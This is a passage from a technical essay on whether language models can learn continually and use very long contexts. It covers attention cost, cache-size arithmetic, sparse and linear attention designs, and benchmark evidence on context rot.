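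The comparison is fair for facts, but a person who has forgotten the words of a textbook can often still solve the problems in it, and Patel cares about that ability. The brain can turn experience into ability. In the usual account, which Transformer describes, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes more gradually. Models have large memories of both kinds, in their contexts and in their weights, but *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that no pathway connects them. An agent can read its notes on what happened in an earlier session, but it still has to work out what to do about it.

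Some researchers think this difference affects performance. According to *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, in-context learning adapts a model quickly and with few resources but typically can't match the gains from updating its weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) argues that what matters is whether a model becomes more competent as the world changes, and that the field is wrong to treat the problem mainly as one of managing context and preventing forgetting.

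One answer is that models do consolidate, but at longer intervals and in the developer's data centre. Each new release is more capable than the last, and if releases came every day instead of every few months, the result would look much like continual learning. This works for skills that many customers share, but less well for something specific to one customer, such as how a laboratory prepares its slides. The developer could train the model on that laboratory's work, but then the agent would be learning through its weights after all.

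In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Greenblatt guesses that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he regards both as differences of degree, and models are improving at both. If he is right, even consolidating skill could turn out to be an engineering problem, though one that involves more than context.

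### What the view predicts

If memory is mainly a matter of resources and engineering, agents should improve steadily at both long tasks and repeated ones without a change to the basic architecture. Larger windows, better harnesses and training in the use of notes should all help. Models trained on long contexts should lose less accuracy as those contexts fill up. If developers train models on long contexts and the usable length still doesn't grow, Amodei's explanation will look wrong.

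If this view is right, an agent with good notes should also keep getting better at its work in a particular workplace, without the early plateau that Patel's view implies. Improvement between model releases can't test this, because a new model may be better at everything. A fair test would keep the model fixed while it gained experience.

Some proponents have also given dates. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. Amodei was more cautious. When Patel asked when an AI video editor would pass his six-month test, Amodei gave about even odds within one to three years (February 2027 to February 2029) and 95 per cent or more within ten.

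## Does the cost of attention cap the length of context?

When Amodei called context length an engineering problem, he was thinking of the memory and data transfer that the key-value cache requires. Sceptics usually point to the computation that attention requires, which grows much faster than the length of the text. Both demands are real, and anyone can calculate them from the design details that developers of open models publish.

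### Why the computation grows with the square

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer contains a number of attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what the token needs from the earlier text, the key encodes what kind of information the token offers, and the value is that information. For the token at position t, the head then takes three steps:

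1. It compares the token's query with the keys of all t tokens so far, by multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the products. This gives t scores.
2. It converts the scores into t positive shares that add up to one (the softmax function).
3. It adds up the t values in proportion to their shares.

Attention compares each token with itself and every token before it, so the thousandth token takes a thousand comparisons. A text of N tokens takes N(N + 1)/2 in total, or about half the square of N. A text of 10,000 tokens therefore needs about 50 million comparisons in each attention head, and a text a hundred times as long needs about ten thousand times as many.

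Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, put the cost of one layer at 2 × H × d × N² arithmetic operations, where H is the number of query heads and d is the length of each query. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, is a good example of the older style of design. It has 80 layers, 64 query heads and queries of 128 numbers. By this formula, attention over a million tokens would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly nine times as many as everything else the model does with that text. At 10,000 tokens attention adds only about a tenth to the rest. One Nvidia H100 chip, running at its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need 24 minutes to read the million tokens. (The real model accepts only 128,000.)

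### Why the cache grows in proportion to the text

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Those don't change, so the server keeps them in the key-value cache. Each token adds the same amount to the cache, however long the text already is:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

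For each token, the server caches a key and a value for every key-value head in every layer. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and every eight query heads share one key-value head, which leaves 8 key-value heads per layer. Each key or value is 128 numbers long (the head dimension), and each number takes 2 bytes. One token therefore needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kilobytes, compared with around four bytes as ordinary text. A million tokens would need 328 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one user's context would fill more than four chips, in addition to the 140 gigabytes that the weights need. The server would also have to read the entire cache again for every token it generated.

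### Storing less for each token

Every factor in the formula except the number of tokens is a design choice. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its designs in detail, has worked on all of these factors. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the part of that model's cache that grows with the context takes 890 bytes per token, 1/437 as much as in the company's first model.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
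|---|---|---|
| Layers that store entries for the whole context | 80 of 80 | 4 of 40 |
| Numbers in an entry | 2,048 (8 keys and 8 values of 128 each) | 640 (one list of 512 that serves as both key and value, and an index key of 128) |
| Bytes per number | 2 | About 0.56 |
| Entries per token in such a layer | 1 | 1 in one layer, ½ in three |
| Bytes per token | 327,680 | 890 |
| Cache for a million tokens | 328 gigabytes | 0.89 gigabytes |

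Of the other 36 layers in the DeepSeek model, 34 reuse entries from an earlier layer and two attend only to the last 128 tokens. Three of the four layers that store entries merge each pair of tokens into one entry, and the fourth stores one per token, which makes two and a half entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes, because DeepSeek stores most numbers in four bits, so a token takes 890 bytes. If it held nothing else, an H100 could hold a quarter of one Llama context or about 90 DeepSeek contexts.

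Small caches also take up little storage. DeepSeek guarantees to store this part of the cache for at least 72 hours. If the coding agent in the earlier example ran on such a service, it could reopen its full session the next morning without the server reprocessing the text.

### Reading only some of the tokens

Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons, which a smaller cache alone does not do. It makes a quick first pass to find the tokens that matter, then applies full attention only to those.

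*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one version of sparse attention. In some layers, the model first merges each small group of neighbouring tokens into one entry. A lightweight component, the indexer, then scores every entry against the current token, using short lists of low-precision numbers. The model applies normal attention only to the highest-scoring entries and to the most recent tokens, which it leaves unmerged. Other layers merge much larger groups, so few entries remain and the model can attend to all of them. With a million tokens in context, the larger V4 model needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10 per cent of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed, although V3.2 already used sparse attention.

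V4.1-Flash reduces the computation further. Each token attends to at most 512 selected entries, and most layers in the second half of the network either reuse an earlier selection or search a shortlist of about 16,000 entries. The computation for each generated token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

Attention computation still grows with the square of the text's length, N, though with a much smaller coefficient. Four layers of V4.1-Flash score every stored entry for every token. In the formula that Lai and colleagues give for MiniMax's version, the indexer picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens, so each token attends to at most 2,048 tokens. The main attention computation therefore grows in proportion to N, but the indexer's computation still grows with N². They report 28.4 times less attention computation at a million tokens. That figure fits a model with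 16 query heads per key-value head and an indexer that uses vectors of the usual length. For such a model, the saving can't exceed 32 times, however long the text is.

In actual running time, reading the input was 14.2 times faster at a million tokens, and generating output was 7.6 times faster. Lai and colleagues trained a model of 109 billion weights each way and found quality on a par with full attention. DeepSeek's comparison is less direct. Before its final training stages, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 on LongBench-V2, a test of long documents, against 44.7 for the previous Flash model and 51.5 for the larger V4-Pro. The developers ran all these tests themselves. DeepSeek also warns that the indexer might pick the wrong entries in untested situations.

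*Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) suggests where such errors might appear. It adds sparse attention to trained models without retraining, and the layers it changes process input about four times faster. At 512,000 tokens, accuracy stays close to that of full attention except on multi-key retrieval, where the model must find one item among many similar ones. It makes sense that a quick first pass would struggle most with this. Agents often face this task, for example when a log contains forty similar error messages and only one matters. A method built in during training may do better, since the model can adapt to it.

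### Replacing the tokens with a running state

Linear attention removes the growing cache altogether. Without the softmax step, the output of a head would be the sum of (q·kᵢ)vᵢ over all the earlier tokens, where q is the current query and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i. This can be rearranged as (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q. The part in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so the model can keep it as a single table of numbers S and update it as each token arrives:

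Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

If each key and value has 128 numbers, the table S holds 16,384 numbers per head, however much text the model has read. The computation for each new token also stays the same. But a table of this size can keep at most 128 keys completely separate. With more keys, looking up one value also brings back traces of others.

Much of the later work has been about controlling what the table keeps. Gated DeltaNet, by Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, uses this rule:

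Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The term in brackets (where I alone would leave the table unchanged) removes some or all of what the table holds under the new key, so that a new value can replace the old one instead of being added to it. The factor αₜ, between 0 and 1, lets the model fade the whole table when the subject changes. Kimi Linear, a 2025 design from Moonshot AI, gives each component of the key its own rate of fading.

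State-space layers have a similar design but come from control theory. Mamba, by Gu and Dao, keeps a state h and updates it as hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, where x is the input. It computes the output as Cₜhₜ. A, B and C depend on the current token, so an important token can change the state a lot and filler can leave it almost unchanged.

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) identifies the drawback of all these designs, which is that the model can no longer look up a token individually once it has gone into the state. An agent that needs the exact name of a function from 300,000 tokens ago can recover it only if the state preserved it.

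Most developers that use such layers therefore also keep some full attention. Kimi K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 full ones, and Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, has three linear layers for every full one, according to Sandlund. Kimi Linear uses the same three-to-one mix, and Moonshot reported that it cut the cache by up to 75 per cent, as expected if only a quarter of the layers store tokens. Moonshot also reported up to six times faster output at a million tokens. The full layers still do quadratic work, so this too reduces the computation without changing how it grows with context length.

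Tan and colleagues catalogued 59 model releases and compared 11 of the strongest open models. They found that the models haven't converged on one design, but the strongest still include some way to look up individual tokens. They point out that their survey can't show that this is why those models are strong.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax tried hybrid attention early, abandoned it, and later adopted sparse attention. Its model MiniMax-Text-01 combined full attention with linear attention. At the end of October, MiniMax (2025) announced that its next major model, M2, had returned to full attention because more efficient types could not yet reliably beat it in a working product. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* reports that M2 had full attention in all 62 layers and a context window of 196,608 tokens.

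*Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, by Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, gives the fullest explanation. The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that connects several pieces of information. The team devised a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but nobody knew whether the test would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or what other weaknesses it missed. The hybrid was meant to save computing power, and answering those questions would have taken a great deal of it.

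Linear attention also had practical problems. In theory, it needs less computation than full attention after only a few thousand tokens, but it was more sensitive to rounding errors, and the usual techniques for reusing cached text and speeding up output did not yet work well with it. Sun thought these problems could be solved.

The company also tried converting a partly trained model so that some of its attention covered only a sliding window of recent tokens. Performance fell noticeably as the context grew. The team concluded that the attention heads that retrieve information from across the whole text had formed early in training, and that later training could hardly change them.

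About eight months later, MiniMax published its sparse attention method and released M3, a model that uses it. Sparse attention keeps an entry for every token, so it avoids the main weakness of a fixed state. Lai and colleagues also say that an existing full-attention model can be converted to it with almost no loss. I read the episode as evidence that saving compute on attention can have drawbacks that ordinary benchmarks miss, and that full attention was a safe choice for a company that couldn't yet measure them. It would be stronger evidence of a lasting barrier if MiniMax had stayed with full attention, or if Moonshot had not later built its flagship as a hybrid.

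### What the theorems rule out

Some people think mathematics has already settled the question. Two kinds of theorem are relevant, and both are narrower than they sound.

In 2022, Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde proved that no algorithm can compute self-attention in substantially less than quadratic time if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true. This conjecture is, roughly, that no general method for solving large true-or-false logic puzzles is much faster than trying every combination. They showed that a fast way to compute attention could also be used to find a special pair of vectors in two long lists without comparing every pair. Computer scientists already knew that this would lead to a faster way of solving the puzzles than the conjecture allows.

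The theorem also covers close approximations, but Alman and Song showed in 2023 that whether a fast one exists depends on the size of the entries in the queries, keys and values. They considered heads whose dimension grows with the logarithm of N. If the entries stay well below the square root of log N, an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in almost linear time. If they can reach about that size, no algorithm can, assuming the same conjecture. This is because small entries give every token a similar share of the attention, so the result is close to an average, which is easy to estimate. When the entries are large, one token can take nearly the whole share, and the algorithm has to find it.

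The second kind of theorem concerns models with a fixed-size state. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener, Kakade and Malach proved in 2024 that such a model can't copy arbitrary texts longer than its state can store. A state of b bits can take only 2ᵇ values. If there are more possible texts than that, at least two must leave the model in the same state, and it can't reproduce both correctly.

In theory, this limit is far off. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, recording each token takes 17 bits, or just over 2 bytes, so a million random tokens need about 2 megabytes. The DeepSeek cache uses 890 bytes per token, more than 400 times as much. A fixed state of 0.89 gigabytes, the size of that cache at a million tokens, could therefore hold about 400 million random tokens, and more of ordinary text, which is easier to compress. Real models run into difficulty much sooner because nobody knows how to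 train them to pack information that tightly. Jelassi and colleagues also tested pretrained models and found that transformers were far better than state-space models at copying text and retrieving information from it.

Neither theorem sets a maximum context length. The first applies to computing full attention in the worst case, so it doesn't cover sparse attention, which computes something else. It also describes how computation grows with length, not how much is needed at any particular length, so it is compatible with a thirtyfold saving at a million tokens. The second doesn't apply to a model whose cache grows, to a hybrid, or to an agent that can reopen the original file. If the model has the question before it starts reading, it may need to keep very little.

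Together, though, the theorems suggest a trade-off. A model that must be able to find any detail in any text has to keep a record that grows with the text, and searching that record thoroughly for every token takes quadratic work in the worst case. Designs that store or search less may miss some details.

### What a million tokens costs

In 2025, Anthropic charged twice its normal input price when a request to its Sonnet models exceeded 200,000 tokens, but it has since dropped the surcharge. A flat price suggests that attention's quadratic computation no longer dominates the cost of serving such long requests, although a company could also be recovering that cost from customers who send short ones.

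Tirmazi and colleagues calculated that condensing 800,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 costs $13, so reading a million uncached tokens should cost at most about $16. That is cheap for a single question about a large body of documents. But an agent's harness sends the whole context again at every step, so the bill grows with the square of the number of steps, even at a flat price per token. An agent that fills its window in 190 steps of 5,000 tokens sends about 91 million tokens in total, which could cost nearly $1,500 at that rate. Anthropic charges about a tenth of the normal price for cached text, which lowers the upper limit to roughly $150.

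Claims of context windows of 10 million tokens or more show that a system can accept that much text, but they are weak evidence that it can use it. Besides the claims by Subquadratic and Magic, Sandlund lists Meta's Llama 4 Scout and the start-up Pokee AI's Pokee-Isaac 28B, both at 10 million. For all four, he cites only the companies' own posts and reports. Meta trained Scout on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on the model to generalise to longer ones. In early results from Fiction.liveBench, an independent test of how well models follow long stories, Scout did poorly at about 120,000 tokens, around a hundredth of its advertised limit. Magic supported its figure of 100 million with a test it designed itself.

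The 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google held back is better evidence about cost, but it dates from 2024.

### How far current designs could stretch

The same arithmetic applies to a year of a coding agent's transcripts, which we estimated earlier at about 250 million tokens. With the Llama design, the cache would take 82 terabytes, and attention for each new token would need several thousand times as much computation as the rest of the model. With the design of V4.1-Flash, the cache would take about 220 gigabytes, less than Llama would need for a million tokens. The computation is harder to keep down. If the indexer adds a quarter to the computation per token at a million tokens, and its work continues to grow in proportion to the context, each new token at 250 million would take about 60 times as much computation as in a short conversation. Hardly anyone would pay for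 that in routine work today, but some customers might for valuable work, and a better index could reduce the computation.

The cost of attention is therefore mainly a barrier in the second sense of "fundamental", a limit on what people can afford at a given date, and that limit has loosened considerably in about three years. The strongest sense fits only a much narrower claim, that under a standard conjecture nobody can compute exact attention over arbitrary text in much less than quadratic time. This section gives no evidence for the third sense, a missing way of learning, since the savings came from redesigning attention and storing numbers more compactly.

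Training on long sequences has become practical too. Patel asked Amodei whether training on long contexts would leave less computing power for other examples. DeepSeek extended its training sequences to a million tokens for about the last quarter of V4.1-Flash's pretraining (11 trillion of 45 trillion tokens). That is far more than a brief adjustment at the end, though it doesn't show what the company gave up to do it.

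By the same estimate, a context of 10 million tokens would need about 9 gigabytes of cache and three or four times as much computation per token as a short conversation. This seems affordable for a company that already sells million-token windows. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish their designs, which may be less efficient. If they aren't, the memory and computation that attention needs can't fully explain why most of these models still stop at a million tokens. A likelier reason is that models make poor use of the context they already have.

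## Can models use everything in a long context?

Tirmazi and colleagues define the effective context window as the length beyond which a model's reasoning gets unacceptably worse, and note that it is often much smaller than the advertised window. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 77 per cent on a retrieval test at 128,000 tokens but 26.3 per cent at a million, according to Google figures reported by R&D World. The effective window also depends on the task, because someone who wants the gist of a long contract can tolerate errors that someone looking for one clause cannot.

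### Four kinds of test

In the easiest test, a model must find one fact hidden in a long, unrelated text. For example, a tester might insert the sentence "The spare key is under the blue pot" halfway through a stack of essays and then ask where the key is. The sentence is easy to find because nothing else in the essays resembles it. Leading models score almost perfectly, but *SCOUT* (2026) warns that such scores make the long-context problem look solved when it isn't.

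MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) makes the planted items hard to tell apart. For example, in a long chat, the user asks for a poem about tapirs eight times, with other requests in between, and gets a different poem each time. At the end, the user asks to see the fourth tapir poem again. The model has to track the order of the eight requests and reproduce the right poem. The score measures how closely its text matches the original.

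GraphWalks tests whether a model can follow links by filling its context with arrows between nodes that have meaningless names. A small example is A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E. Some questions ask for a node's parents, which are the nodes with arrows pointing to it, so the parent of D is B. Others ask for all nodes exactly a given number of steps away, a task called breadth-first search. D and E are two steps from A, and the model can't look for the second arrow on either path until it has found the first. The F1 score penalises both missing and wrong nodes.

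In the hardest kind of test, the evidence is spread over the whole text. Suppose a model is given a log of a year's server failures and asked how many followed a software update. It has to judge every entry and keep count. An agent faces a similar task when it must work out from a long history why its fixes keep failing.

### Early evidence of context rot

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models were more accurate when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the text than when it was in the middle. *RULER* (2024) tested a wider range of tasks and found that effective context lengths were far below the advertised ones.

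*NoLiMa* (2025) tested models on questions that don't share words with the passage containing the answer. For example, if a story mentions that Marta lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question is which character has been to Paris, searching for the word "Paris" doesn't help. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster on these questions than on ones that shared words with the passage.

In July 2025 the database company Chroma reported that performance declined across 18 leading models as their inputs got longer. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, credits this study with the name "context rot". Liu also points out that longer texts contain both more tokens and more material that could be mistaken for the answer, and that these early studies mostly didn't separate the two.

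### Does length alone do damage?

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of length by itself. They took short problems that models can usually solve, split each into the evidence (everything needed for the answer) and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. The evidence stayed in one piece at the start of the text, where it is easiest to find.

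They used four sets of problems: school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU), short programming exercises (HumanEval), and their own task, VarSum, in which the model sees the values of 50 variables and must add three of them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word, and counted any wrong character as a failure.

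At first the filler was essays by the investor Paul Graham. With 30,000 tokens in context, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, could still recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 per cent. On VarSum, the model could find the numbers but often failed to add them up. At about 7,000 tokens, its accuracy had already fallen by 59 per cent from a baseline of 96 per cent, while recitation had fallen by only 8 per cent.

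Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space in case the essays had been distracting the models. Llama and a second small model, Mistral 7B, still lost at least 7 per cent on every task at 30,000 tokens, and Llama lost 48 per cent on VarSum. They then moved the blank space to the front, so that the evidence came directly before the question. The losses were smaller but still reached 20 per cent for Llama and 17 per cent for Mistral.

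The last control was to mask the filler, so that the model's attention could not reach it at all. The model then processed the same tokens as in the short version, except that their position numbers placed the question 30,000 tokens after the evidence. Accuracy still fell:

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
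| VarSum | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy when the added context was blank space. GPT-4o lost nothing on VarSum at 30,000 tokens, and its largest loss on any task was 7 points. Gemini 2.0 also lost nothing on VarSum and gained 6 points on GSM8K. The figures for Claude are harder to trust because two of its four rows in the published table are identical, and the text and the table name different versions of the model. Its MMLU score fell to about 15 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four options, so something other than weaker reasoning was probably involved, such as refusals or answers in the wrong format.

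Du and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, in which the model first recites the relevant evidence and then solves the problem in a fresh context containing only the recited text. With 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. The remedy works only if the model can already find the right evidence.

### A challenge to the controls

Liu repeated part of the masking experiment with two other open models and found a similar loss, of 11 to 18 points on MMLU at 30,000 masked tokens. But Liu doubts that masking measures the effect of length, because it leaves a huge gap in the position numbers, and such gaps don't occur in training.

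To test this, Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. At 32,000 tokens, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code 96 to 99 per cent of the time when the filler was visible. When Liu masked the filler, accuracy fell to between 48 and 54 per cent. The gap in positions evidently reduced accuracy more than the filler tokens did.

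Blank space was also a poor control. Du and colleagues had chosen it as the least distracting filler they could think of. The same model scored 59.1 per cent on MMLU with no filler. With about 4,000 tokens in context, it scored 57.5 per cent with ordinary neutral filler and 36.0 per cent with blank space. But length could still hurt reasoning, because Liu didn't test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,000 tokens, and the original loss with readable essays remains unexplained.

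Liu attributes the problem to competition from similar statements. When the filler consisted of other sentences about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 per cent at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. But some of those sentences gave the river a different code, and the question didn't indicate which one to choose. Even with perfect recall, a reader facing two codes could only guess. With one rival code, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the intended code about a quarter of the probability it had in a short context, whereas an ideal guesser would give it half. So a good part of the measured loss comes from the ambiguous question. In contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens with no rival code for the river, accuracy stayed at 97 per cent or above, although many of the sentences had the same form. Every context of 4,000 tokens or more contained a rival code, so the experiment can't show whether merely similar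 sentences reduce accuracy in long contexts.

MRCR is a better test of competition because its questions have one correct answer.

### Retrieval scores in 2026

The table gives scores on the eight-needle version of MRCR v2, the hardest setting, roughly in order of model release. Anthropic published the figures for the first four models, taking its rivals' scores mainly from the outside evaluator Context Arena. OpenAI published the last two. The rest come from secondary sources: GPT-5.4 from AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*; Opus 4.7 from All Things How, which cites Anthropic's system card; and GPT-5.5 from the website CodingFleet.

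| Model | 128,000 to 256,000 tokens | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | – | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4% | – | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.9% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | – | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | about 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | – | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0% | 96.3% |

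Small differences in this table mean little, because the evaluators and the amount of reasoning allowed varied. For instance, OpenAI reported 70.0 per cent for GPT-5.2, while Context Arena measured 63.9. Scores from before December 2025 may come from an earlier release of the test, which OpenAI corrected that month. R&D World warns that Google moved to the eight-needle version from an easier one. Anthropic's "256K" score covers prompts between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, so it shouldn't be compared with OpenAI's score for 256,000 to 512,000 tokens.

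Even so, these differences are far too small to explain the improvement. In about a year, the best score near a million tokens rose from around 25 per cent to 96 per cent, while the size of the context window hardly changed. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said when it released Opus 4.6 that it was addressing context rot partly by improving the model itself.

Opus 4.7 was better at coding than Opus 4.6 but scored 46 points lower on MRCR at a million tokens, so long-context retrieval doesn't automatically improve as models become more capable. It seems to depend on what the developer trains for.

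OpenAI's result for Astra is limited evidence. OpenAI published this version of the test, MRCR, and ran it on its own model. Because the test is public, any developer can train on similar problems. OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Anthropic's or Google's newest models. MRCR's many near-identical distractors resemble a coding agent's context, which often contains several versions of the same function, and the agent has to identify the latest. A common objection is that ordinary users rarely create such contexts, which may be true of someone who uploads a report.

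### Following links

Opus 4.6's GraphWalks scores fell much more with length. The test's million-token set mixes 100 problems of about 256,000 tokens with 100 of about a million, and Anthropic reports a score for the whole set and another for the shorter half. If all problems count equally, the score on the longer half follows by subtraction:

| Model and question | Shorter half (reported) | Whole set (reported) | Longer half (calculated) |
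|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, breadth-first search | 44.9 | 25.6 | 6.3 |
| Opus 4.6, breadth-first search | 61.5 | 41.2 | 20.9 |
| Sonnet 4.5, parents | 81.0 | 50.2 | 19.4 |
| Opus 4.6, parents | 95.1 | 71.1 | 47.1 |

Opus 4.6 was therefore nearly perfect at finding parents at 256,000 tokens, but scored about half as high at a million. Its breadth-first search was unreliable at 256,000 tokens and very poor at a million. The same model scored 78.3 per cent on MRCR near a million tokens. Errors accumulate when one step depends on another, so a model that finds each arrow 90 per cent of the time will complete a chain of five only 59 per cent of the time.

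Mowshowitz reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* that Opus 4.7 scored 58.6 on breadth-first search and about 76 on parents. If those figures cover the same mixed set, Opus 4.7 improved substantially at following links but got much worse at telling similar items apart. CodingFleet gives 45.4 and 58.5 for GPT-5.5, but a direct comparison would be unreliable because Anthropic changed the test. It reworded the breadth-first question, which some models had misunderstood, and corrected a scoring rule that gave no credit for correctly answering that no node qualified. Half the problems were also too long for Anthropic's public service, so outsiders couldn't repeat the full test.

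Anthropic's tests have since moved further from simple retrieval. The long-context section of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes only GraphWalks. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports only ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must rebuild the source code. Opus 5 passed 83 per cent of the hidden tests after one session of up to a million tokens. Each new session started with an empty context but kept the code so far, and by the fifth session Opus 5 passed 93 per cent. The work is realistic, but the card doesn't compare it with the same work in a shorter context, so the result doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses to length.

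### Combining evidence

The evidence on combining information is less encouraging, but most of it predates the newest models. *SCOUT* cites one earlier benchmark in which accuracy dropped sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the key information was only implicit, and another in which models failed to combine evidence scattered across a document.

*ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on a range of long-context abilities, at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models' scores fell by a roughly constant amount each time the length doubled. Beyond that, the results diverged sharply. Models that reason before answering scored higher on average at every length, and they lost a smaller share of their score as the length grew.

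*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested how context length affects models' answers to questions about documents. Across 26 models, the median drop in score between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens was 10.4 percentage points, and three large Llama models dropped more than 25. With more text in context, most models also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents never mentioned. Llama 3.3 70B did this 42 per cent of the time at 32,000 tokens and 54 per cent at 128,000. One model's score didn't drop, so a decline over that range isn't inevitable, but 128,000 tokens is about an eighth of a current context window.

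### Why accuracy falls

Researchers have proposed three main causes.

The first is that attention spreads over more tokens. In each attention head, the share that goes to the relevant passage is

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

where s* is the passage's score against the current query and the sum covers the scores sⱼ of all the other tokens. Suppose the relevant token scores 10 and every other token scores 0. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, the relevant token gets half of the attention when there are 22,000 others, but only about 2 per cent when there are a million. If training raises its score to 14, it gets 55 per cent even at a million. A text ten times as long needs only 2.3 extra points to keep the same share. Close imitations of the passage do far more damage than filler, because their scores are high too.

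Liu's measurements fit this account. Across more than 126,000 trials on five small models, the share of attention left on the relevant sentence accounted for between 35 and 58 per cent of the variation in the loss, while the length of the text (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for at most 8 per cent. In one model, accuracy hardly suffered until that share fell to about 35 per cent, and then it collapsed. These are correlations, since Liu didn't change the attention directly, and the ambiguous questions affect them too. Theorists have proved that attention of this kind can't stay sharp as the text grows without limit, and training can't change that. But training can widen the gap in scores enough to keep attention sharp at a particular length, and sparse attention removes most of the competing text before the model calculates the shares.

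Another proposed cause is that models encounter positions they didn't see in training. A transformer needs position information to know that one token came before another, and a model trained on short texts may handle a distance of 500,000 tokens badly. Liu's comparison of masked and visible filler supports this directly, at least for gaps with nothing in them. Training on full-length texts should remove the problem, and numbering positions differently may too. *MSA* (2026) combined sparse attention with position numbers that don't depend on the total length of the stored text. On a question-answering test, its score fell by only 8.8 per cent between 16,000 and 100 million tokens, while the score of Qwen3-4B, the standard model it was based on, had collapsed by 512,000 tokens. The developers ran the test themselves, and they changed both the attention method and the position numbering, so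 the result can't be attributed to the numbering alone. The questions were also designed around finding passages rather than reasoning over all 100 million tokens.

The third explanation is that long training examples are scarce. Few documents run to a million tokens, and fewer still require a reader to connect the beginning with the end, so even a model trained on long texts gets little practice at this. Du and colleagues cite earlier work that traces poor long-context performance to models seeing short distances much more often than long ones during training, which overlaps with the problem of unfamiliar positions. The uneven MRCR scores also suggest that the choice of training material matters, but this evidence is indirect because developers of the leading models don't disclose how much practice each model had. A program can easily make synthetic examples for retrieval by planting an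 item and checking the answer, but it's much harder to generate a year of realistic work with questions that depend on all of it. Training should therefore be able to fix this problem too, but more slowly for the tasks that matter most to agents.

### Ceiling or skill?

When models have to find and distinguish specific items, context rot appears to be a weakness that training can reduce. Scores at context lengths near a million tokens rose from about 25 to 96 per cent in a year, and one developer's score rose and then fell by more than 40 points between releases. A fixed limit would not allow such changes. Amodei's claim that quality drops because of how developers train their models fits this evidence well.

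Following links looks trainable too, since scores rose from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and apparently again to Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.6 still scored much lower at a million tokens than at 256,000. Whether models can be trained to combine evidence across a whole text remains open. Reasoning models' scores fall less, which suggests that training can help, but no public test shows a model that counts, compares and draws conclusions as well over a million tokens as over ten thousand. An agent that relied on a year of transcripts in its context would need this ability most, because the lessons of a year's work are rarely written down in one place.

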